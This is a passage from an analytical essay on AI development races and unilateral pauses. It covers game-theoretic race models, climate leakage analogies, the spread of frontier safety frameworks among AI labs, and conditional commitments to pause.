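If teams know only their own capabilities, the weaker ones take more risks. If they know everyone's, how much risk the leader takes depends on its lead over the second-place team. The table shows the chance of disaster that the model's formulas give when capabilities range up to 2 and enmity is 1.

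| What teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Their own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

Knowledge adds to the danger here because teams can tell when a shortcut could decide the race. Lower enmity reduces the danger. With two teams that know everything, halving enmity cuts the chance of disaster from 42 to 23 percent. Adding teams does not always increase the danger. Going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from 3 to 1.3 percent if teams know only their own capabilities, enmity is 0.5 and capabilities range up to 5. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and a weak team is less likely to win against four others than against one.

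The danger of letting a rival catch up is clearest in the version of the model where everyone's capability is known. Suppose enmity is 0.5, the leader is 0.3 ahead, and its safety level is 0.6. The second team can overtake only by choosing a safety level just under 0.3, for a payoff of about 0.3. Letting the leader win is worth half of 0.6, which is also 0.3, so the second team has no reason to try. If the lead shrinks to 0.15, the leader can hold off the second team only by cutting its own safety level to 0.3, which raises the chance of disaster from 40 to 70 percent.

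By this account, a pause that only gives away half the developer's lead would be harmful. But the teams in the model choose their level of safety once and then the race ends, so there is no time for a pause to produce safety research or change anyone's plans.

### What luck and time change

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck. A state that is ahead by d, after subtracting the performance it gives up for safety, wins with probability

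1 / (1 + exp(−md))

where m measures how decisive a lead is. With a lead of 0.1, a state wins 65 percent of the time if m is 6 and 88 percent if m is 20. When m is small, a shortcut buys little, so states take fewer risks. A pause should also tempt rivals less in a field where luck counts for a lot.

Luck also changes the effect of information. States compete less when they learn they are far apart, but cut corners when they learn they are close. In the main illustration by Emery-Xu and colleagues, the second effect is stronger only when m is above about 6. Below that, a race is safer when states know everyone's capability than when they know only their own. The danger from information in the earlier model therefore applies mainly to races that a small lead can decide.

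*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models a race over time between two states. Each gains knowledge at random intervals, so the one behind may catch up, and each can use the technology now or wait until it understands the risks better. If enmity is moderate or the laggard is weak, the laggard uses a risky technology only if it catches up, so letting it catch up increases the danger. But if enmity is high and the laggard is fairly capable, it cuts corners on safety because it is behind, and catching up reduces the danger. In that case, a leader's pause could make the rival more careful.

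The same model is a reason for caution about sharing what a lab learns during a pause. Making a dangerous technology somewhat safer can persuade states to use it that would otherwise have held back, and the risk from the extra use can outweigh the improvement. Large improvements in safety avoid this problem.

Models from 2025 and 2026 focus more on pausing itself. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that each choose between pausing and racing towards superintelligence, where racing carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe. The result depends mainly on how bad they think a catastrophe would be compared with the value of winning. If both think it bad enough, both pause, and if neither does, both race. The paper calls the two outcomes in between Trust and Subversion. In Trust, which is a stag hunt, each state will pause if it expects the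 other to. In Subversion, the leader pauses because it fears a catastrophe and expects to win anyway, while the laggard races because it sees a small chance to overtake.

The laggard in Subversion behaves like the trailing lab in the earlier example. Roussel and colleagues find that a mutual pause is easier to sustain when the winner's advantage is smaller, because the loser has less to fear. They also find that close races are the hardest to stop.

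A rival that keeps developing at full speed after the leader pauses may still intend to cooperate. In the cooperative equilibrium that Fudenberg and Koh describe, the follower always develops at full speed until it catches up, and both firms hold back only after that. The leader accepts this because it expects the follower to stop racing once they are tied. A rival that meant to keep racing would look the same while it was catching up, so the speed at which a rival closes the gap is poor evidence of what it will do next.

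These models still simplify heavily. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), for example, assumes two evenly matched players and a fixed rate of learning about safety. A player therefore cannot use a delay to do more safety research than usual, which is often the main purpose of a pause.

### What emission cuts show about partial offsets

Economists have studied a similar problem in pollution, where every country benefits from cuts but would prefer that others make them. Hoel (1991), in *Global environmental problems*, asked what happens when one country cuts its emissions by more than its own interest requires. If the countries never negotiate, the others respond by cutting less, but total emissions still fall. If they negotiate afterwards, total emissions can be higher than if the first country had not made its extra cuts.

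*Unilateral Emissions Abatement* (Sturm and Weimann, 2004) gives a numerical example. Five countries cut emissions by X in total. For each of four of them, one more unit of cuts is worth 500 − X and costs six times the amount that country is already cutting. At first the fifth country cuts 30 and each of the others cuts 47, for a total of 218. The four stop there because one more unit would be worth 282 to each of them and cost 282. If the fifth country raises its cuts to 40, further cuts become worth less to the other four, so each reduces its own to 46. The total rises only to 224, which means they have offset 4 of the 10 extra units.

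Negotiations can wipe out this gain because a country that has already committed to cuts bargains from a weaker position. The others can count on its cuts even if the talks fail, so they have less reason to offer cuts of their own. A lab that pauses unconditionally before proposing a joint pause may have the same problem, since it can no longer offer its own pause in exchange for its competitors'.

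Hoel left out the possibility that a good example might inspire others. Sturm and Weimann tested this with 120 economics students, after teaching them the game. In 12 groups of five, one student chose first and the others saw that choice. Most leaders began near the level of cuts that was best for the group. In three groups the others followed almost to the end. In seven, most followers exploited the leader, and in the other two everyone acted selfishly from the start. Total cuts averaged about 290 when a leader moved first and about 249 when everyone chose at once, but the difference was not statistically significant, and the leaders earned no more for leading. These students already knew all the costs and benefits, like the informed followers in the experiment by Potters and colleagues, who also seldom copied their leaders.

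The result can change if the first move reveals information. Brandt (2003), in *Unilateral actions*, supposes that countries are unsure how much cuts cost but know that their costs are similar. A country that discovers cuts are cheap can show this by making large ones, and others may then cut more. But the country most likely to go first is the one that expects the biggest response from the others, so the response will probably be smaller than it expected.

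When some countries cut emissions, emissions in others rise through trade. Factories that pay for their emissions may lose customers to factories elsewhere that don't. Economists call this carbon leakage and measure it as the share of a cut that reappears abroad. Copeland and Taylor (2005), in *Free trade and global warming*, distinguish it from free riding, in which a government cuts less because others have already reduced the damage. Similarly, if an AI lab pauses, its customers might move to a competitor, and a competitor might decide that the world is now safe enough for it to take more risks.

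*Carbon leakage in emissions trading systems* (Chen, Di Gregorio and Paavola, 2026) reviews 64 studies of schemes that make firms buy permits to pollute. Models predicted that 27 percent of a cut would leak on average, with estimates from −8 to 90 percent. Leakage can be negative because clean technology spreads too. Studies of actual outcomes found no significant effect on international trade, although firms shifted investment to places outside the schemes. *How different climate policies affect carbon leakage through trade* (Hemmerlé, Kruse and Pisu) estimates leakage in manufacturing across 49 countries from 2000 to 2020. The median was about 3 percent and the average 14 percent, with much higher rates in small open economies and in industries such as basic metals.

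Observed leakage rates may be low partly because governments gave vulnerable industries free permits, and nobody gives a pausing lab anything comparable. Even so, most estimates are well below 100 percent, so a unilateral cut usually reduces total emissions. In the models that Chen and colleagues reviewed, extending participation to cover another 10 percent of world emissions lowered leakage by almost 5 percentage points.

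A ton of carbon does the same damage whoever emits it, but a month of AI development may be more dangerous at one lab than at another. Suppose a careful lab gives up 100 units of work, each carrying one unit of risk, and 27 of those units move to a competitor where each carries five. Total work falls by 73 units, but total risk rises from 100 to 135. At this leakage rate, which is the average in the models, a pause would increase risk whenever the competitor was more than about 3.7 times as dangerous per unit of work. The climate evidence therefore gives some reason to expect a pause to slow the field as a whole, but little reason to expect it to make the field safer if the work moves to a careless lab.

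### Keeping a lead in order to spend it later

A careful developer in the lead might decide to continue for now and save its pause for when it matters most. Once it was close to a dangerous capability, its researchers could study the hazard in a real system, and warnings would be harder to dismiss. If it stopped earlier, a less careful lab might take the lead and make the important decisions instead. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a similar argument in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that the United States should stay well ahead of China, because a two-month lead would leave no margin for safety. Anthropic's 2026 safety policy also draws on the idea that a careful developer can do more good at the front.

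How long a leader can pause without being overtaken depends on how quickly the follower moves. In the model in *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a leader that pauses alone at the best moment can stay stopped for about 12 months before the follower overtakes it. That figure barely changes if AI progress takes twice as long, but it is largely an assumption, because the model's fixed inputs include a follower that starts six months behind and needs 12 months to catch up.

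Fudenberg and Koh's framework helps to show the effect of delaying a pause. Suppose the leader is six months ahead, both labs run at full speed except when the leader pauses, and safety research moves half as fast. If the leader pauses for the first six months of the year, safety research gains three months on the most advanced model. The labs are then level, and if both run for the rest of the year, that gain disappears. If the leader instead pauses for the second half of the year, safety research first falls three months further behind and then makes up those three months. The gap between safety research and the most advanced model is the same at the end of the year under both plans, but it is wider during the year if the leader delays the pause.

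On these assumptions, waiting is better only if a later pause is more productive. If safety researchers worked at full speed during the later pause because they finally had the right system to study, they would end the year three months closer to the frontier than under the early pause. Waiting could also make sense if today's models were harmless and the danger began only at a higher level of capability. The argument for saving a lead depends on how much safety research needs advanced models, and on whether the leader can tell when it is approaching the dangerous level.

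Critics of this strategy reply that getting ahead speeds up the race. Emery-Xu and colleagues give an example from the 1950s, when the Soviet Union exaggerated its progress on long-range missiles. In 1957 Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning them out like sausages. The US Air Force already thought the Soviets were far ahead, and the United States responded to this largely imagined lead with a rapid build-up. By 1961, when it learned of the mistake, it had 40 such missiles and the Soviet Union had 4, and by 1965 it had more than 1,000.

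An AI lab that gets ahead can provoke its competitors in the same way, and they and their investors can also see from its products what is possible. This objection is strongest if competitors have money, chips or staff in reserve. If they are already going as fast as they can, a larger lead cannot speed them up much. The leader could try to hide its progress, as South Africa did with its nuclear weapons programme, which did not set off a regional arms race. But hiding progress would make mutual restraint harder to sustain.

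The leader may also never use its lead to pause. Its profits grow as it gets further ahead, so stopping costs it more. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a leader races for a while and then pauses as planned. But when the most advanced model is too far beyond what safety research can handle, the leader in their framework prefers to race forever, because safety research would take too long to catch up. A lab that intends to pause later could reach that point without changing its values.

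A leader can also give up part of its lead without pausing. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models a bargain in which the leader shares some of its technical discoveries and the laggard agrees not to pursue one dangerous kind of technology. When the prize for being first is large, such a bargain can prevent a race only if the gap between the two is neither too small nor too large. A leader hoping to make this trade can therefore wait too long or get too far ahead.

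## How safety frameworks spread from one lab to the next

A lab that promises to stop at a dangerous level of capability keeps working until it reaches that level, so its rivals get no chance to catch up before then. Rivals can respond by publishing similar promises. Anthropic published the first safety framework in September 2023. By early 2025 twelve companies had one, and since January 2026 California has required the largest developers to publish one. Anthropic counts this as a success for leading by example. But the companies faced the same risks, the same officials and the same critics, so they might have written similar documents anyway.

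### Why governments adopt each other's policies

Political scientists have studied a similar problem among governments. The share of countries that were democracies rose from under 30 percent in 1980 to almost 60 percent in 2000, and over the same years many countries sold state-owned companies and opened their markets. Simmons, Dobbin and Garrett (2006), in their *Introduction* to a set of studies of these changes, attribute much of this to policy diffusion, in which governments influence each other's choices, rather than to each government deciding independently, perhaps in response to a common shock such as a change in world prices. They describe four ways diffusion can happen.

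| Mechanism | Why a government adopts another's policy | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Learning | The policy seems to have worked elsewhere | Adoption follows measurable success |
| Competition | It fears losing trade or investment | Adoption follows a move by direct competitors |
| Imitation | It wants to resemble a government it admires | Adoption follows a move by admired or similar countries, whatever the results |
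| Coercion | A more powerful actor rewards or punishes it | The powerful actor favours the policy, and the adopters depend on that actor |

The mechanisms are hard to tell apart, because each can make a government more likely to act once its neighbours have. Shipan and Volden (2008), in *The Mechanisms of Policy Diffusion*, tried to separate them by studying anti-smoking rules in the 675 largest American cities from 1975 to 2000. They illustrate learning with a person who avoids a hot burner after seeing what happens to someone who touches it, and imitation with a child who jumps off the garage roof because an older brother did.

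To measure imitation, Shipan and Volden asked whether the nearest bigger city in the same state already had the rule. If it did, a city was three times as likely to adopt the rule in any given year. But this difference could also reflect learning from the neighbour or the influence of other cities in the state. After they accounted for the share of the state's population already living under such a rule, competition and state law, the neighbour's adoption raised the odds by only about 58 percent. If the neighbour had acted at least two years earlier, the increase was about 28 percent, which might have been chance. Bigger cities imitated less, and the effect disappeared at a population of about 1.2 million.

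Competition discouraged cities from adopting smoking rules. A city was less likely to adopt one if the places around it had none, as one would expect if it feared losing customers to them. States also coerced cities through laws that barred local rules, which cut the odds of adoption by 94 percent.

Anyone who looked only at the order in which neighbouring cities acted would have greatly overestimated how much they imitated each other. The same mistake is easy to make with AI companies, and there are too few of them for a similar statistical analysis.

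Governments also learn selectively. In one of the studies that Simmons and colleagues introduce, Lee and Strang found that rich countries cut public-sector jobs after seeing evidence that this had helped other economies, but gave little weight to evidence that larger public sectors were good for growth. In their conclusion to a later book on the same research, Garrett, Dobbin and Simmons report strong support for competition and imitation as explanations. They think fully rational learning requires more information than governments have.

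### Adopting a policy in name only

Sociologists have found similar patterns among companies, schools and hospitals. *The iron cage revisited* (DiMaggio and Powell, 2000; first published in 1983) describes three ways that organisations in the same field grow more alike even as their managers try to change them. In coercive isomorphism, political pressure can force them to adopt the same practices. In mimetic isomorphism, organisations that are unsure what to do copy others that seem successful. Normative isomorphism comes from the professions, whose members share training and contacts and take the same ideas from one employer to the next.

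An organisation that copies a practice for its reputation has little reason to carry it out. In 1977 the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued that organisations conform to "rationalized myths", widely shared beliefs about what a proper organisation has. The review *Isomorphism, Diffusion and Decoupling* describes how these myths take hold more firmly as more organisations conform. Decoupling occurs when an organisation adopts the expected structure but continues its daily work as before. For example, a company could appoint a safety committee but never let it delay a product.

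Decoupling can happen even when everyone acts in good faith. Simmons and colleagues cite a study by Strang and Chang of international treaties that guaranteed welfare rights. Many countries ratified them, but welfare spending rose afterwards only in developed countries, because the others did not have the money. A small AI company might likewise sign a promise to test for dangerous abilities without having anyone who can run the tests.

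### From one company's policy to state law

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, introduced the idea of a safety framework in 2023, according to its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy on 19 September 2023. The policy defined AI Safety Levels, loosely modelled on laboratory safety levels for handling dangerous microbes. If a model could help people make biological weapons, for instance, Anthropic would have to protect it better against misuse and theft. Anthropic wrote on its website in 2024 that it had wanted to offer an example for others to draw on (Anthropic, 2026).

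OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework on 17 May 2024. Four days later, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit that South Korea and Britain hosted in Seoul. They promised to publish frameworks with risk thresholds before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, and not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. Four more companies signed later.

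Naver, a South Korean internet company, and Magic, an American start-up, published frameworks in the summer of 2024. Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, the Canadian company Cohere and the Emirati company G42 followed in February 2025, when Elon Musk's xAI released a draft. The chipmaker NVIDIA brought the total to twelve of the twenty signatories. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six that had published nothing, including Mistral in France and Zhipu in China. IBM had summarised its existing practices but had not published a framework for severe risks, and Samsung's framework covered AI that runs on its devices.

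In China, industry bodies and research institutes did more to spread safety frameworks than individual companies did. In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed safety commitments drafted by the country's AI Industry Alliance. The Shanghai AI Laboratory and the consultancy Concordia AI published a framework with risk thresholds in July 2025. But DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu (now called Z.ai) had not published their own frameworks by June 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026).

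Governments also began to write safety frameworks into law. The European Union published its code of practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025. Companies can sign it to show that they comply with the AI Act, and signatories with the most capable models must give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets set criteria. California's Senate Bill 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed that September, requires large developers to write, publish and follow a framework. New York's governor signed a similar law, the RAISE Act, in December 2025.

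The new laws resemble what companies were already doing. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a review of American and foreign legislation up to June 2026 by the Washington think tank CSIS, finds that the most demanding state bills failed, while modest ones that mirrored industry practice passed. In 2024, for example, Governor Newsom vetoed a stricter California bill that would have required developers to be able to shut down their models. Voluntary frameworks made it easier to pass a law, because legislators could point out that leading companies already had them. They may also have encouraged legislators to settle for what companies had already accepted.

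*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) notes that California can now fine a developer up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework, though it is unclear what counts as a violation. The threat of a fine binds a company more firmly than criticism alone would, but it also gives a cautious lawyer a reason to recommend promising less. Companies that sign the European code have less room to do this, because they agree to go ahead with a model only if they judge its risks acceptable under criteria they have set in advance.

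### What the companies promised

METR compared the twelve published frameworks in December 2025. Nearly all the companies promised to protect their model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft, but fewer said when they would stop work.

| Element | Frameworks that include it | Companies without it |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards against misuse after release | 12 | None |
| Some form of oversight | 12 | None |
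| Protection of model weights | 11 | Naver |
| Capability thresholds | 9 | Cohere, Naver, NVIDIA |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 | Cohere, Magic, NVIDIA |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 | Amazon, Cohere, Naver, xAI |
| Testing designed to bring out a model's full abilities | 7 | Cohere, Magic, Naver, NVIDIA, xAI |

Unsurprisingly, fewer companies promised to halt development than promised some form of oversight, since halting could cost them far more. But cost does not explain the whole pattern, because thorough testing is much cheaper than halting and yet appears in the fewest frameworks. Smaller companies may lack the staff to test thoroughly.

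The counts also group very different promises together. Microsoft commits to pausing development and deployment if it finds a risk it cannot sufficiently mitigate. NVIDIA mentions only "mechanisms to pause development when necessary". OpenAI would halt further development of a model at its Critical threshold until it had specified adequate safeguards, but its chief executive or a designee makes the final deployment decisions and can accept any remaining risk. Google DeepMind gives examples of when it would consider a risk acceptable, including when its security matches that of other companies' similar models.

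A precise threshold can still be lax. xAI is unusual in setting numerical limits. It will deploy a system only if it answers fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions on biology and chemistry, which is fairly strict. But its limit for dishonesty on a test called MASK is 1 in 2, so a model could lie in almost half the cases and still pass.

The leading companies' frameworks are most alike in the dangers they cover. Eleven of the twelve companies list biological or chemical weapons, and six list AI that automates AI research. Anthropic set one threshold at the point where a model could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, make or obtain such weapons and use them. OpenAI's High threshold is meaningful help to novices with a basic relevant background, and one of Microsoft's is meaningful help to someone with a scientific or technical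 education. Cohere concentrates instead on harms its business customers are more likely to encounter, such as malware, child sexual exploitation and discrimination.

### How outsiders graded the frameworks

Stelling and colleagues at the French nonprofit SaferAI graded the same twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in older industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34 percent, Cohere lowest with 8 percent, and the median was 18 percent. The median score for having an executive in charge of risk was zero, and seven companies scored zero on internal audits. Every company scored below 25 percent on stating how much risk it would tolerate. Many frameworks also described important steps, including pauses, with phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate."

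The study also indicates how much the companies had learned from one another. A company that adopted the best practice among the twelve on every criterion would score 54 percent, three times the median and well above Anthropic's score. The gap was widest for governance, where the combined best practices would score 75 percent and the median company scored 20. Companies could have copied an audit rule or a risk officer's job description without new research, so they seem to have copied the idea of a framework more readily than the details that would make it work.

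SaferAI graded documents, and a company can do more or less than it has written down. In its 2024 review of its own compliance, Anthropic reported finishing one round of tests three days late and leaving basic techniques out of some tests. It considered the added risk minimal. These lapses are minor, but outsiders know of them only because Anthropic disclosed them. Outsiders have little comparable information about most other companies.

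In 2026, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for limits on advanced AI, asked seven experts to grade nine companies. The table shows each company's grade for safety frameworks next to the date of its first framework.

| Company | First framework | Grade for frameworks, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | September 2023 | B− |
| OpenAI | December 2023 | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | May 2024 | C |
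| Meta | February 2025 | C− |
| xAI | February 2025 (draft) | D |
| Z.ai | None | D− |
| Alibaba | None | D− |
| DeepSeek | None | F |
| Mistral | None | F |

Companies that published earlier got better grades. Tolbert and Zucker found a similar pattern in their 1983 study of how American cities adopted civil service reform from the 1880s onwards. At first, a city's own circumstances predicted whether it would adopt the reform, but they mattered much less once any proper city was expected to have it. The AI companies that published first may likewise have cared more about what their frameworks said, while later ones may have mainly needed to have a document. But the early companies have also had more time to revise their frameworks, and Anthropic's was in at least its eighth version by May 2026.

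Z.ai and Alibaba had published no framework but received a D−, largely because the experts gave them credit for Chinese regulation. Mistral's F may partly reflect secrecy, since the European code requires signatories to give their frameworks to the AI Office but not to publish them in full.

### Why the other companies followed

OpenAI's framework appeared three months after Anthropic's and used the same basic idea of linking safeguards to tested abilities. Imitation may explain only part of the similarity, because OpenAI had probably begun some of the work before Anthropic published. OpenAI announced a team and a planned policy on catastrophic risks in late October 2023, only five weeks after Anthropic's framework came out, and a large company seldom starts and announces such a project that quickly.

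The leading labs also had a common source of ideas. In May 2023, researchers from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and the Alignment Research Center, where METR began, published a joint paper, *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, arguing that developers should test models for dangerous abilities and use the results to decide whether to train or release them. The three companies could therefore have arrived at similar frameworks without seeing each other's drafts.

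The companies have continued to share people and advisers. Several of Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI, as did METR's founder, Beth Barnes. METR has worked with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon on pilot risk assessments, and it also gives technical help to the EU's AI Office. It has drafted example frameworks and offers to advise companies that are writing their own, according to *Published company policies*, its index of companies' frameworks. This fits what DiMaggio and Powell call normative isomorphism, in which organizations become more alike through shared professional training and networks. When a company and a regulator use the same definition of a threshold, both may have got it from METR.

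Learning from rivals' results explains little of why the twelve companies in the first wave published safety frameworks. All twelve had published before Anthropic first activated its stricter ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025, so none could have known whether a framework would hold up when a model came close to a dangerous threshold. They could learn only that publishing one did no obvious harm to a company's business. OpenAI introduced comparable biological safeguards in July 2025. It may have been following Anthropic's example, but its own models had also become more capable and its framework called for the safeguards.

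Governments had a clearer effect on timing. Before its summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, the British government asked leading AI companies to publish their safety policies, and six did so in late October. In an accompanying guide, the government recommended "responsible capability scaling", a phrase close to the title of Anthropic's policy. Google DeepMind published its framework the following May, four days before the Seoul commitments, and used the British government's phrase to refer to the wider discussion.

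An even larger group, six of the twelve companies, published in February 2025, the month of the Paris deadline. If the twelve frameworks had been spread evenly over the 18 months from September 2023, fewer than one a month would have appeared. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon had known of Anthropic's policy for almost 17 months and had answered the British request, but they published full frameworks only when the deadline they had accepted arrived. Anthropic's example alone had not been enough to make them publish sooner.

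Governments applied only mild pressure, though, and the eight signatories that did not publish a framework for severe risks faced no penalty. This is weak coercion by the standard of Simmons and colleagues, who would look for adopters that depended on the governments making the request. A public promise may have mattered more to Microsoft and Amazon, which sell to governments and large companies, than to a start-up that few officials had heard of.

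Even the first frameworks may also have been partly an attempt to influence or prepare for regulation, since the EU was negotiating its AI Act throughout 2023. The evidence for this motive is stronger for later revisions. The Future of Life Institute observes that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published or updated fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached. California's bill cannot explain any of the original twelve frameworks, because they had all appeared before its sponsor rewrote it to cover frameworks in the summer of 2025.

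Judging by the dates, Anthropic seems to have influenced what other companies' frameworks said more than whether they published one. OpenAI and Google DeepMind were already working on the problem and would probably have published something anyway. Cohere and G42 might well have published nothing without the Seoul commitments. But signatories to those commitments agreed to produce the kind of document that Anthropic had already shown to be possible, so Anthropic may have influenced some companies indirectly, through governments.

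### The race to the top

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gives a different account in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He describes a "Race to the Top", in which a company shows that a responsible practice is possible and market forces then push others to match it. He stresses that the phrase does not mean rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI.

Amodei's main example is recruitment. Anthropic has recruited thousands of candidates, and many chose it because of a responsible practice. When someone accepts an offer for this reason, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down which practice persuaded them. He writes that once a few candidates have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He has sometimes seen a similar effect with customers and the media.

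Competition can spread safety practices between labs. A lab that adopts a popular practice can gain researchers, which encourages its rivals to adopt the practice too. In Shipan and Volden's study, competition had the opposite effect and discouraged cities from adopting policies.

Amodei's account should apply best to companies that compete with Anthropic for researchers. OpenAI and Google DeepMind do, and they were the next to publish frameworks. But Meta and xAI also compete for them and waited for the Paris deadline, while Naver and G42 rarely do and published anyway. Recruitment could therefore have helped frameworks spread to OpenAI and Google DeepMind, but it explains little about the other four companies. It may explain more about smaller practices, which spread with less publicity, but Amodei does not name a practice, company or date that outsiders could check.

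The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the idea but worries that it can mislead rivals. A candidate who wants a job at Anthropic has to fit its culture, and so may cite a practice without caring much about it. Companies that hear this reason then overestimate how much the practice matters to recruits. Candidates give up almost nothing by naming a practice, so doing so fails Spence's test for a credible signal. Amodei's request makes the problem worse, since some candidates will repeat a reason mainly because their new employer asked them to.

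Suppose a safety practice costs a rival 30 a year, and each researcher who turns the rival down costs it 10. Four researchers a year say they chose Anthropic because of the practice. If that is true of all four, the rival gains 40 by adopting the practice and ends up 10 ahead. If two of them would have gone to Anthropic anyway, it gains only 20 and ends up 10 behind. Mowshowitz thinks the effects are usually good, because the practices are mostly worth having. But a rival that discovers it overestimated the gain could drop the practice and give less weight to what later candidates say.

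Recruitment is unlikely to spread expensive forms of restraint. Using the same numbers, if a long pause would cost the rival 1,000, it would need to win or keep 100 researchers to break even. Competition for staff can lead companies to publish a framework or let in outside testers, but it would make a company stop training only if researchers felt very strongly about it.

Mowshowitz's larger objection is that the strategy also speeds up the race to build superintelligence. Amodei partly agrees. He writes that a leading company can do more to raise other companies' standards, but that being ahead also accelerates the field, and that the strategy still works to some extent for a company that is not in the lead. Mowshowitz thinks this weakens the case for leading, because Anthropic could improve its rivals' practices from second place without advancing the frontier as much. He also considers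 Anthropic's standards badly inadequate, so he thinks bringing everyone up to them would not make up for a faster race.

Amodei replies in effect that Anthropic's record supports the strategy, and that the company has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. Mowshowitz agrees that it sometimes does, but says that at other times it does not, or has no real choice. They disagree mainly about how much the improved practices reduce the danger. Some acceleration may be acceptable if the practices remove most of it, but if they remove only a little, the loss of time to prepare could easily outweigh the benefit.

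### Anthropic's own assessment

When it released the third version of its policy in February 2026, Anthropic (2026) assessed whether the earlier versions had worked as it had hoped. It concluded that they had made it develop stronger safeguards and had encouraged other companies to adopt similar standards. As evidence, it wrote that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar frameworks "within a few months". It also pointed out that some companies had since introduced filters much like its own against biological weapons, and that the ideas behind voluntary frameworks had helped shape laws in California, New York and the EU.

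The evidence that Anthropic influenced the law is fairly good, since the laws require the kind of document it pioneered. The evidence that it influenced other companies is weaker. Google DeepMind published its framework eight months after Anthropic's, and Anthropic does not discuss whether the government summits or the joint work of 2023 could explain the similarities. Anthropic also has an interest in believing that its example worked, because that belief helps to justify building frontier models at all.

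Anthropic was less satisfied with another part of its plan, and this admission is more persuasive because it does not flatter the company. It had hoped that when a model reached a threshold, the evidence would help persuade other companies and governments to act. This happened only to a limited extent, because the tests were inconclusive. Its models came to pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic could no longer argue strongly that they were safe, but the results did not prove that they were dangerous either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were still ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies ended.

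When Anthropic was unsure how dangerous its models were, it applied the stricter safeguards as a precaution. That was a reasonable way to manage its own risk, but it gave rivals little reason to follow. Since Anthropic itself was uncertain, a competitor could see the safeguards and still think the danger was unproven.

Anthropic also concluded that governments had acted more slowly than it had hoped, and that it might not be able to meet its own stricter requirements without help. The research organisation RAND had judged that protecting against the most capable state hackers was not currently possible and would probably require help from national security agencies. Anthropic therefore divided its new policy into measures it would take whatever others did and measures it recommended for the whole industry, and it withdrew its earlier promise to pause on its own.

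## Commitments that bind only if rivals do the same

Anthropic replaced its promise to pause unilaterally with promises that depend on what its competitors do. Conditional promises protect a lab from rivals that would exploit its restraint. They can also give a rival a stronger reason to stop than an unconditional promise does, as long as the rival can tell when the condition is met.

### How a condition changes a rival's choice

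In the earlier stag hunt, each lab gets 4 if both stop and 1 if both continue. If only one stops, it gets 0 and the other gets 2. Suppose the leader promises to stop if and only if the rival stops, and can see what the rival has done before it acts. A rival that believes the promise expects 4 from stopping and 1 from continuing. The leader doesn't risk getting 0, because it never stops alone.

The same conditional promise also works in the prisoner's dilemma. An unconditional promise fails there because the rival gets 5 by continuing while the leader stops. The conditional promise rules out that outcome, so the rival again has to choose between 4 for stopping and 1 for continuing. If the rival thinks the leader will keep its word with probability q, it expects 4q from stopping and 1 from continuing, so stopping is better even if q is only slightly above one quarter.

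In June 1963, President Kennedy announced that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other states did not. He risked little, because fallout would soon have revealed a Soviet test. The Soviet Union signed a treaty banning atmospheric tests that August, though the two governments had been negotiating a ban for years.

A lab can word its condition in two ways. If it promises "I will stop if you stop", it can continue until its rival stops. If it promises "I will stop unless you go ahead", it stops first. Two sincere labs that both make the first promise may each wait for the other and both continue, whereas two that make the second promise both stop.

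The second promise is riskier, because a lab that stops first loses ground if its rival keeps running, until it notices and resumes. Suppose the payoffs in the stag hunt are for a full year, and the rival either stops for the whole year or not at all. If the rival keeps running and the lab takes three months to notice, the lab averages 0.75 for the year, compared with 1 if it had never stopped. Stopping first is then worthwhile if the rival has more than a one-in-nine chance of stopping. If the lab takes six months, the chance has to be more than one in five. If it can't observe its rival at all, the chance has to be more than one in three, the same as for an unconditional pause.

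A conditional promise can also fail because the lab that made it decides whether its rivals are showing the same restraint. A lab under pressure from investors has an incentive to conclude that a competitor has gone ahead, and even an impartial lab will make mistakes. If two labs have stopped, and each has a 5 percent chance every month of wrongly concluding that the other has resumed, their restraint has only a 29 percent chance of lasting a year.

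### The early clauses about competitors

Safety frameworks have taken careless competitors into account from the beginning. When METR introduced the idea in 2023, it suggested that companies could reserve the right to continue if others rushed ahead, provided they openly admitted that their own work was no longer safe. Anthropic's first policy contained an exception of this kind. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, it applied only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless bad actor was about to cause a global catastrophe.

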